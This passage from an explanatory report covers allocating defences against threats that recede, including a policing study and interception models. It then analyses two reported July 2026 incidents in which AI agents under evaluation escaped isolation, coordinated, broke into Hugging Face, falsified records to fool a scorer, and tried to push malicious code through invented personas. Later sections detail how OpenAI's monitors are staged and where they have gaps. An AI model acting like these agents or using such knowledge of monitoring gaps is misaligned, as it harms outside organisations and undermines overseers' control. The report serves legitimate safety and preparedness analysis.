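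Crime in the five boroughs fell by 11 per cent relative to the rest of London. The fall was in theft, robbery and violent and sexual offences, which police on the street might prevent. Burglary and criminal damage, which happen more often at night or in residential areas, did not fall detectably. Draca and colleagues estimated that 10 per cent more police activity reduced crime by about 3 per cent. *Panic on the streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2011), a published version of the study, puts the reduction at 3 to 4 per cent.

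When the extra police left, crime returned to normal. For the rest of the year it was about 3 per cent lower than expected, a difference that could be due to chance. If the police had reduced crime mainly by arresting the most active offenders, more of the fall should have lasted. The quick return suggests that offenders were responding to the police they could see.

The bombings also kept people away from central London, so there were fewer potential victims. During the six weeks, Underground journeys in the five boroughs fell by 22 per cent relative to the other boroughs. But they recovered gradually until the end of the year, whereas police hours and crime both changed sharply when the operation ended. Journeys fell most at weekends, but excluding weekends from the analysis hardly changed the results.

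The size of the effect is less certain than its timing. Allowing for each borough's own crime trend cuts the estimated fall in crime from 11 to about 6 per cent. The study also measured the effect of a brief increase in police, whereas a defender whose threat has receded is usually considering a long reduction.

Crime persisted in London, whereas in the inspection game it disappears once checks pass the threshold. One likely reason is that offenders differ. Someone who would gain 3 from a crime and lose 9 if caught is deterred by a 25 per cent chance of a check, while someone who would gain only 0.5 is deterred by a chance of about 5 per cent. When defences shrink, such offenders return a few at a time, which gives the defender some warning that a single organised opponent may not give.

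### Whether crime moved elsewhere

A defence that moves harm to another place or time is worth less than it seems. Suppose patrols cut thefts by 100 in one district, but 40 of those thefts happen next door instead, so the patrols have prevented only 60. Comparing the two districts would give a difference of 140, because thefts fell by 100 in one and rose by 40 in the other.

Draca and colleagues checked whether crime had moved out of the five boroughs by comparing them only with neighbouring ones, where displaced offenders would most likely have gone. If crime had moved there, the estimated fall in street crime should have been larger than in the comparison with all of London, but it stayed at about 11 to 13 per cent. They could not test whether offenders moved to quieter streets within the same boroughs.

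Draca and colleagues describe an earlier study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky that shows how local protection can be. After a terrorist attack on the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, police guarded Jewish institutions across the city. Car thefts near them fell by about 75 per cent relative to unguarded areas, but there was no sign of a reduction one or two blocks away, so a thief deterred by a guard could have moved a short distance and stolen a car there.

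Crime can also move to another time. In London it did not rise above normal after the police left, so offenders do not seem to have postponed their crimes. Jacob, Lefgren and Moretti (2007), however, did find displacement in time. They used changes in the weather, which affect crime for reasons unrelated to policing, and found that weeks with unusually high crime tended to be followed by weeks with less. Draca and colleagues summarise two possible reasons. A thief who has just stolen something valuable needs money less the next week, and someone who has settled a score has less reason to attack again.

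By the same reasoning, a temporary crackdown should give some offenders more reason to act afterwards. The London data are too noisy to rule out a small rebound. They also cover thousands of mostly unconnected offences, so they are weak evidence about a group planning one large attack that it can postpone for months.

### Several threats in successive rounds

So far the defender has faced one opponent at a time. When several threats arrive together, a defender who can see the results of each response can move capacity to the threats that remain.

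Quick feedback makes the same capacity more effective. Suppose two missiles are approaching, and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the missile it targets. A defender who fires four interceptors at once, two at each missile, has a 56 per cent chance of stopping both. If the defender fires one at each, checks the results and then fires the other two at whatever is left, the chance rises to 69 per cent.

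*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a general version of this problem. The defender has a fixed number of interceptors per round and learns after each round which threats remain. If all the threats are equally hard to stop, the defender does best by dividing the interceptors as evenly as possible among them. This minimises the expected time to stop them all and maximises the chance of doing so by any deadline.

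If some threats are harder to stop than others, the best division depends on how much time is left. With two threats and a deadline, the defender should aim more of the first round's interceptors at the harder threat when more rounds remain, because it may need many attempts while the easier one can wait. In one example, the defender faces three threats and has three rounds with three interceptors in each. A single interceptor has a 10 per cent chance of stopping the first threat, 20 per cent for the second and 90 per cent for the third. The best opening is to aim two interceptors at the hardest threat, one at the next and none at the easiest.

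An even split is still a good choice for a defender who doesn't know which threats are hard. In the small cases that Chen and colleagues could solve exactly, it fell short of the best policy by at most 15 per cent on average. Simple rules that accounted for difficulty usually did better.

The model is less useful for deciding how large a reserve should be, because all the threats are present from the start and the defender must use each round's full capacity, since none can be saved. The threats also do not adapt. A real opponent could send easy targets first and hold back the hard one until the defender had committed its interceptors elsewhere.

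Moving capacity also leaves a gap where it came from. In *Defending against Contagious Attacks on a Network with Resource Reallocation*, Bai, Lin and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who sees the defences before choosing a target and a defender who can then move resources between neighbouring sites. Neighbours can safely lend their resources if the attack stays at one site, but they need them if it spreads. In a network where a central site has nine neighbours and all ten sites need one unit of defence each, an attack that spreads from the centre to every neighbour requires ten units. One unit at the centre would be enough if all ten sites could share it at once.

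A recallable reserve shared by several hospitals or computer systems may therefore be large enough for isolated emergencies but far too small for one that affects them all.

### Threats that do not plan

Most hazards that governments prepare for do not come from an opponent. Iowa's emergency planners list 16 hazards, according to *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (Akbari and MacKenzie, 2025). Seven are weather or geological events, two are diseases, and five are technological or infrastructure failures, which people sometimes cause deliberately. Only the other two, cyberattacks and bombings, always involve malicious people.

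Past frequency is a reasonable guide to future weather. Iowa had nine severe winter storms in 44 years, so Akbari and MacKenzie use a probability of about 20 per cent a year. Spending more or less on preparation does not change how likely storms are. They also give bombings a fixed probability of 2.4 per cent a year before any new protective projects. That number is harder to interpret, because past attacks depended partly on the protection in place at the time. Rios and Rios Insua report that other researchers have criticised modelling terrorists' actions as random events.

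The best way to divide a budget also depends on whether the threat plans. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares random threats with planning opponents when each unit of defence at a site reduces the damage by a constant amount. If the threat is random, the defender should concentrate spending on the sites where it prevents the most harm, but against an opponent the defender should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

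For example, an unprotected site A and an unprotected site B would each suffer 60 units of damage if hit. The defender has 12 units of defence, each of which prevents 2 units of damage at A or 4 at B. A chance hazard is equally likely to hit either site, while an opponent picks the one where the damage is greater:

| Division of defence | Average damage from a chance hazard | Damage from an opponent |
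|---|---|---|
| All 12 units at B | 36 | 60 |
| 8 units at A, 4 at B | 44 | 44 |

Preparing for an opponent when the threat returns by chance adds 8 units of damage, and the opposite mistake adds 16. The defender should therefore spread the defence if the probability that the threat is an opponent exceeds one in three. Different numbers would change the threshold, but the defender would not need to be certain that somebody is planning an attack before guarding against one.

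Recallable capacity is also safer against a threat that returns by chance than against an opponent who chooses when to return. Suppose a team spends 30 per cent of the year on work that it cannot leave in time. A chance threat would return during those weeks 30 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, where having no reserve costs an average of $150 million a year, the average loss would be $45 million a year. An opponent who returned just as often but could see when the team was away would choose those weeks, and the loss would approach the full $150 million. Keeping the team's schedule random and secret would bring the loss back towards $45 million.

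## What two AI incidents in July 2026 show about timing

In July 2026, AI agents attacked outside people and organisations during two tests of their hacking ability. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI ran one of the tests, and its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran the other. OpenAI and AISI have both published dated accounts, so we can use measured delays in the timing rule instead of invented ones.

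Neither incident was the return of a receded threat. OpenAI calls its incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and AISI had not seen agents try to manipulate real people before. But a defender who has cut monitoring because a danger seems rare would be in a similar position, with few people watching and no recent experience of the danger.

### Six weeks of signs at OpenAI

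OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents, and cases of disallowed internet access |
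| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents' activity crashes a shared software service; responders find that agents had taken administrative control of it, rebuild it and tighten access |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, six minutes after midnight |
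| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool raises an alert at 12:03; responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and blocks ExploitGym completely |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI reports all work with the main model's family shut down, then stops all training and use of that model and its derivatives |
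| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

People at OpenAI noticed the behaviour about six weeks before the intrusion and again two weeks before it. The June responders worked out that agents were exchanging messages, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that this was happening or why it mattered. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. As with British rearmament, people noticed the problem sooner than they decided what to do about it, but at OpenAI this was partly because the news did not reach the people in charge.

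The early July fixes held for about a day after evaluations resumed. OpenAI had blocked the routes its responders knew about, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for others. The agents that restarted the messages also ran on a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages, and rebuilding the service could not undo that training. The fixes therefore resembled insecticide spraying, which suppresses malaria but leaves its R0 unchanged.

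### The intrusion and its discovery

The agents first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 on 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrative access across several groups of servers. By the end they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the immediate consequences were limited, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

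Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems without knowing where it came from, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to the police. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's alert came two days later, triggered by different activity that the agents had directed at OpenAI's own systems. Investigators following up the alert found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. If the agents had not targeted OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

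If serious harm began with the first leak of Hugging Face's internal credentials, early on 11 July, and the 19 July alert was the first sign OpenAI acted on, its warning time was about minus eight days. Counting from the 5 July alert instead gives a warning of more than five days. But a long warning is of little use if the response addresses the wrong threat. OpenAI did act on the 5 July alert, but it treated the problem as a compromised service when the larger problem was what the agents were trying to do.

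### How quickly the agents organised

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

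More than 50 agents joined the main exchange within a few hours of its first message. About ten hours after that message, another agent joined, became the main coordinator and sent other agents hundreds of assignments. Many more agents joined on 10 and 11 July as OpenAI, unaware that it was adding to the attack, launched new batches of evaluations. Stopping new launches on 9 July would probably have made the attack much smaller, even if nobody had yet understood what the agents were doing.

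The agents were trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI first said they were looking for the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had an answer and wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway, while others refused.

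Wijk and colleagues also found small falsifications, meant to fool the scorer, in roughly 7 per cent of the agents' records they assessed. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, and says none of the tampering it observed altered the logs its monitors use. The long delay before the July alert therefore seems to have come mostly from a lack of monitoring, not concealment. An AI system trying to hide from its developer could remain unnoticed for longer, and might wait for a period of weak monitoring, as the patient opponent in an inspection game does.

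### The British tests

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated computer networks in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

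AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

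On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

AISI had no monitoring for watching the evaluation as it ran. General security monitoring picked up the unusual traffic, and an agent that avoided the anonymity network might have continued for longer. AISI had accepted open internet access when models were less capable, and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as they improved. Britain's Ten Year Rule had a similar weakness, because it stayed in place after the conditions that justified it had changed.

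### Before and after the alert

In both incidents, nearly all the time passed before the alert:

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the activity | 8 July, renewed internet access | 25 July, first unsanctioned action |
| Alert | 19 July | 28 July |
| Time before the alert | 11.5 days | Between 2 and 3.5 days |
| Time after the alert | 5.6 hours until responders began stopping runs | Up to 1 hour until all runs had ended |
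| Share of the time before the alert | 98% | About 98% |

Halving the response time at OpenAI would have saved less than three hours, while halving the time before the alert would have saved nearly six days. The comparison between the two organisations is less exact, because OpenAI's response time of 5.6 hours covers only the period until responders began to stop runs, and some shutdowns took ten more days. OpenAI also had a much larger job, because its ExploitGym experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents.

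A short response time still mattered, because agents can work fast enough to do serious damage in a few hours. Between the alert and the first stops on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, in OpenAI's cloud systems. They also took control of one of the machines that its research environment ran on.

Response time would have mattered even more with an earlier alert. If OpenAI had received one at 16:07 on 11 July, when the agents first ran a command at Hugging Face, and had responded as fast as it did on 19 July, it would have begun stopping runs at 21:41. That was about two hours before the agents gained their first administrator-level view of a group of servers. With AISI's response time of an hour, OpenAI would have acted at 17:07, before the agents found keys to Hugging Face's code repositories and internal network that evening. Neither response would have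 prevented the first theft of credentials, which happened that morning.

Outsiders limited the damage in both cases. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own servers, and the maintainer rejected the malicious code. A developer should not count on such help when deciding how much monitoring to keep, because the next target may have a weaker security team.

### Safeguards missing from the tests

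OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure everything the models could do. The evaluations ran without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work, the standing instructions to stay within bounds, or the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, which OpenAI considered the riskiest work. They did not cover these evaluations, so the attack came from a lightly monitored part of the company.

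OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have flagged the activity. When it ran the reviewing model on records of the incident, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. In another experiment, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. OpenAI also says the monitoring in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

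These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the safeguards would have stopped the intrusion. The alert of 27 June was correct, but responders let the run continue. The filters would also have flagged the hacking that ExploitGym requires, so someone would still have had to separate the intended attacks from the others. A test of dangerous abilities needs monitoring that detects when an agent leaves its permitted area, even if OpenAI has to switch off the filters.

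### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new rules requiring monitoring of all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a more capable model, they covered every use with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

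Under the August rules, OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Britain in the 1930s lacked this kind of trigger, which is tied to an action decided in advance.

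The system works in stages, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains. Detectors first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI passes a random 5 per cent of what they clear to the next stage, in case they missed something. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent work, and an investigating agent examines anything suspicious more closely. Because the detectors are so sensitive, OpenAI sends internal coding work and reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models straight to the reviewer. It is moving towards checking these at least every 30 minutes.

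OpenAI built what it calls a Control Room to act on alerts. It can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). If the check, the alert and the decision each took their full 30 minutes, the model would stop about an hour and a half after the activity began. That is well within the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face, but an intrusion nine times as fast would finish before the model was stopped.

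OpenAI later replayed the July incident with its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. But the technical report dates the first renewed internet access to about 76 hours before the breach. The replay may have started from a later escape on the night of 9 July. If so, it doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the earlier one. OpenAI had also used its investigation to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. They may do less well against something new, like the students who improved only at finding the letters in their probes.

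A real escape on 20 September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July the corresponding delay was eleven and a half days, about a thousand times as long. The fast detection in September shows that the July delay was avoidable, though one case is not enough to establish how many escapes the monitors miss.

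OpenAI estimated in August that the new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored, a substantial amount to divert from other work. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the July incident, and training of its most advanced models for 11 days after the September one.

### Why the incidents give no return rate

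The evidence on delays is limited. Most of the reported times come from OpenAI and AISI, which have an interest in how people judge their response. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and let OpenAI remove non-public information. More importantly, their remit excluded the company's detection and response, so they did not check the delay before the alert. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR is due to assess OpenAI's monitoring. AISI also plans an independent review with METR.

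The dates are still fairly credible, because they are unflattering and Hugging Face's disclosure independently establishes one of them. Two cases can only show how long the steps took on those occasions. Estimating a return rate would also require counting all similar incidents and the opportunities for them to occur.

Even the number of incidents is uncertain. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe case it has identified, but it has notified dozens of third parties about other activity and was still reviewing past records in September, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In November California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the intrusion as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". AISI is also checking its earlier evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

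AISI's figures seem to give a rate of 8 per cent (10 of 122 runs). AISI used Mythos 5 in 43 runs, which included nine of those 10, so the rate for that model would be 21 per cent. But the runs were not independent, since some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so the same events could be counted as 19 incidents, 10 or only a few.

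The rate also depends heavily on the task. ExploitGym has 898 problems, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. AISI's agents also faced a hard task, and in some runs faulty instructions led them to believe that it had no permitted solution.

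Both organisations had reduced the safeguards, which could matter even more. If ordinary instructions and software make this behaviour 100 times less likely, as OpenAI's experiment suggests, a rate measured in these tests would greatly overstate how often it happens when a product is in normal use. The rate could still be too low for a more capable model tested under the same conditions.

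## Dividing monitoring and containment for advanced AI

Nobody can work out from the July incidents how often the threat will return, but AI developers still have to decide how much monitoring and containment to keep, and which systems to use them on. Four things limit what they can do: computing power for automated monitors, expert reviewers, responders on call, and the authority to stop a running system.

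A developer can buy more computing power, although the system OpenAI introduced in August needed about a fifth as much as the models it monitored. But people still have to read the alarms that automated monitors produce. In the earlier example, a second automatic check cut this reading from 842 hours to 25. Extra computing power is therefore most useful where it saves reviewers' time.

Expert reviewers are harder to find. In October Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the step but called it a pilot, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their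 time keeping up with the company's documents and to leave some things unreviewed.

Responders have to be available whenever an alarm comes, including at night. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs.

Authority is scarce for a different reason, since someone else has to grant it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared outside evaluators to bank regulators. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who spots a dangerous run but can't get anyone to stop it adds no warning time.

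### What "receded" means for an AI system

A developer might think a danger has receded because engineers fixed the flaw behind it, the latest tests found no problems, or no incident has occurred for some time. This evidence comes from particular models in particular conditions, and a new model can make it out of date.

Fixes can fail even without a new model, as OpenAI's did in July after about a day. Clean test results can also mislead. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers cannot put a model in every situation it might meet, so they rely on a limited set of test environments. More capable models are better at noticing details that look staged, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI found more signs of GPT-6.2 Astra recognising tests than its predecessor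 did. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time and interprets the equal scores as a setback.

The direction of the error is not obvious, though. In one OpenAI study, models that thought a lot about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

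*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the clearest example of a danger that is low for now. The three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it is weak evidence about the safeguards themselves.

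Limited AI capability resembles a low R0 in malaria, which keeps the disease rare even where control is poor, but AI developers are raising capability deliberately and quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. If a developer took six months to rebuild a monitoring team at that pace, its models would by then have advanced as much as they previously did in almost a year.

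Anthropic finished training one internal model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. When METR published its verdict on the July models on 20 October, at least one newer model existed. A second METR assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

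Anthropic had also become less confident. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and models scored too close to the top on its best tests of research ability for the results to be informative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

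AI developers have one advantage over malaria programmes, because they decide when a new model arrives. They can treat each one as a possible return of the threat and add monitoring before it starts training with tools. Waiting until public release could be too late, since the model that escaped at OpenAI in September was still in training.

### Watching everything or the systems with the most access

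One view is that developers should monitor all capable agents. OpenAI moved to this position after July, and Chinese official guidelines recommend automated real-time monitoring of generative models' inputs and outputs, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

The best argument for broad monitoring is that developers are poor at predicting where trouble will start. At OpenAI, it started in evaluations that the company barely monitored. Similarly, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, which screen for dangerous biological and chemical requests. Broad monitoring also provides evidence about ordinary work, which OpenAI uses to complement its fixed tests.

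Others would concentrate on the systems that could do the most damage. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, emphasises where a system operates, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. Developers can already observe and change these things, but they can't yet read a model's goals reliably. An agent that can only draft text needs less watching than one that can change production software. Anthropic takes a somewhat similar view in its report, judging that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use.

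Concentrating defences on the systems with the most access fails when the list of permissions is wrong. OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had given them, and AISI kept a decision about internet access that it had made for weaker models. A developer who sorts systems by access therefore has to check what each one can actually reach, including some that supposedly can't reach anything important.

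An invented example suggests how far to concentrate. Suppose a team has 80 hours of review to divide between agents with high access and all the others. The benefit in each group grows with the square root of the hours, so four times the work doubles the benefit, and an hour among the high-access agents starts out twice as valuable. The best split is then in proportion to the squares of the values, or 4 to 1:

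| High-access agents | All other agents | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 0 hours | 17.9 |
| 64 hours | 16 hours | 20.0 |
| 40 hours | 40 hours | 19.0 |

Ignoring the less powerful agents is a worse mistake than treating the groups equally. The first few hours of review in a neglected area are valuable because they may show that the developer was wrong about it. The team should choose what to review there at random, for the same reasons that apply to inspections.

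### Prevention before detection

A third group would spend first on making dangerous actions impossible. Zhang and colleagues compare this to favouring building codes that prevent fires over fire escapes. They want developers to adopt frontier safety policies, in which a company commits in advance to the safeguards it will apply once its models reach particular dangerous capabilities.

The most forceful version comes from two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They start from a formula that banks use for loans, where the expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the money lost, times the amount at stake. For an AI agent this becomes

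*expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius*

The blast radius is how much the action can affect. Nagaraj and Lee consider many agents built on the same model. Suppose a hundred firms each use an agent with a 1 per cent chance of serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about one firm fails in an average year and the others can absorb the loss. If every failure comes from a flaw in the shared model, no firm fails in 99 years out of 100, and all hundred fail in the remaining year. The average is the same, but adding more firms no longer spreads the risk. Monitors can share a blind spot in the same way.

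For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of monitoring changes the chance that it eventually happens, given their assumptions. Only the underlying hazard rate matters. With a hazard of 1 per cent a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is

*1 − e^(−0.01 × 10) ≈ 9.5%*

Halving the hazard lowers this to about 4.9 per cent. Better monitoring leaves it at 9.5 per cent.

Their last chapter adds an arms race between attackers and defenders to the analysis. If a developer removes a dangerous ability completely, for instance by never connecting an agent to a payment system, the protection holds however skilled attackers become. A detector loses value as attackers improve, so the defender has to keep putting resources into it to restore that value. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that once attackers are capable enough, the defender should put no resources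 into detection.

A much simpler model than theirs shows how that could happen. Suppose each unit of money spent on prevention removes 4 units of harm, and each unit spent on detection removes 12 divided by the attacker's capability. At a capability of 2, detection removes 6 units of harm, so it is the better use of money. At 3, both remove the same amount. Above 3, prevention removes more, so the whole budget should go to it.

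The jump to zero spending on detection depends on returns that never diminish. With the square-root returns of the previous example, a defender facing a capability of 6 would still put a fifth of the budget into detection. Real defences probably behave more like this, since defenders use the easiest ways to restrict an agent first and later ones interfere with its work.

The stronger conclusion about irreversible harm follows almost directly from an explicit assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. But some reviews happen before the action takes effect. In the AISI incident, a human maintainer refused the malicious code, and many companies require approval before an agent deletes data. Anthropic's report separates monitoring that looks at activity afterwards from blocking measures, which include reviews of proposed code changes and classifiers that can stop an action.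 If blocking reviews count as prevention, Nagaraj and Lee's result is true but modest, because it means only that discovering irreversible harm afterwards cannot undo it.

They also assume that monitoring cannot affect the hazard rate. In July, signs of trouble appeared at OpenAI about six weeks before the intrusion. A developer who catches half of such early signs and acts on them could halve the hazard, so monitoring could also serve as prevention.

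Prevention also needs maintenance, as OpenAI found in July. A developer will not know that a barrier has failed unless somebody checks, so maintaining prevention requires some detection. Completely removing an ability avoids this problem, but an agent that can write and run software has abilities nobody listed.

Nagaraj and Lee say that their numbers are illustrative and that fitting the model to real data is the main open problem, so no company could use it to find the capability level at which to stop funding detection. The model is most persuasive for a narrow class of actions that are fast, irreversible and affect many systems at once. A developer should remove permission for these actions before considering monitoring.

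### Keeping capacity for emergencies

The remaining position is that somebody should hold capacity ready for when the other defences fail. This applies the usual argument for a reserve to loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses that term to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. It recommended that developers write escalation procedures, practise them in regular exercises and prepare fast, flexible containment.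 OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the sort of threshold the report found missing, though it covers only one company.

Gruetzemacher divides manageable incidents into two types. In an accidental incident, systems interact too quickly for people to supervise, or depend on each other in ways nobody intended. The harm stops once someone breaks the connection, so the right tool is a circuit-breaker. This is an automatic stop that operators install beforehand and can reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. In an adversarial incident, a system works against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher recommends planned escalation for these, in which responders verify the situation and obtain authority for each step. The mildest measures isolate particular systems. The most severe would shut down power or production, causing terrible damage to prevent something worse.

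Circuit-breakers suit a receded threat particularly well because they need little staff time in quiet periods. Similarly, the defences that did best against rare pathogens in the immune models needed no upkeep. Gruetzemacher thinks developers and governments could introduce circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty. They still need testing, because a stop that nobody has tried for two years may not work.

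His framework leaves out detection, although he expects response to be useful even where detection is poor. In the July timelines, nearly all of the elapsed time came before the alert, which suggests that he is wrong about this, at least for fast incidents. A reserve of responders is much more useful to a developer who has already shortened the delay before the alert.

China has added AI to an emergency system it built for other disasters. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September define four levels of severity and follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. An existing system already has trained staff and clear responsibilities, which would take years to develop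 in a new one. However, Zhang and colleagues think that much of the technical work is still missing and that current rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

Rules on reporting incidents are also spreading, but their deadlines are too long for a report to start the response. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and New York's new law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All these limits are longer than the 13 hours that OpenAI's agents needed at Hugging Face. Reports on this schedule help other developers learn from an incident, and perhaps contain a long one, but whoever runs the system has to respond first.

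### Dividing 100 reviewer-hours

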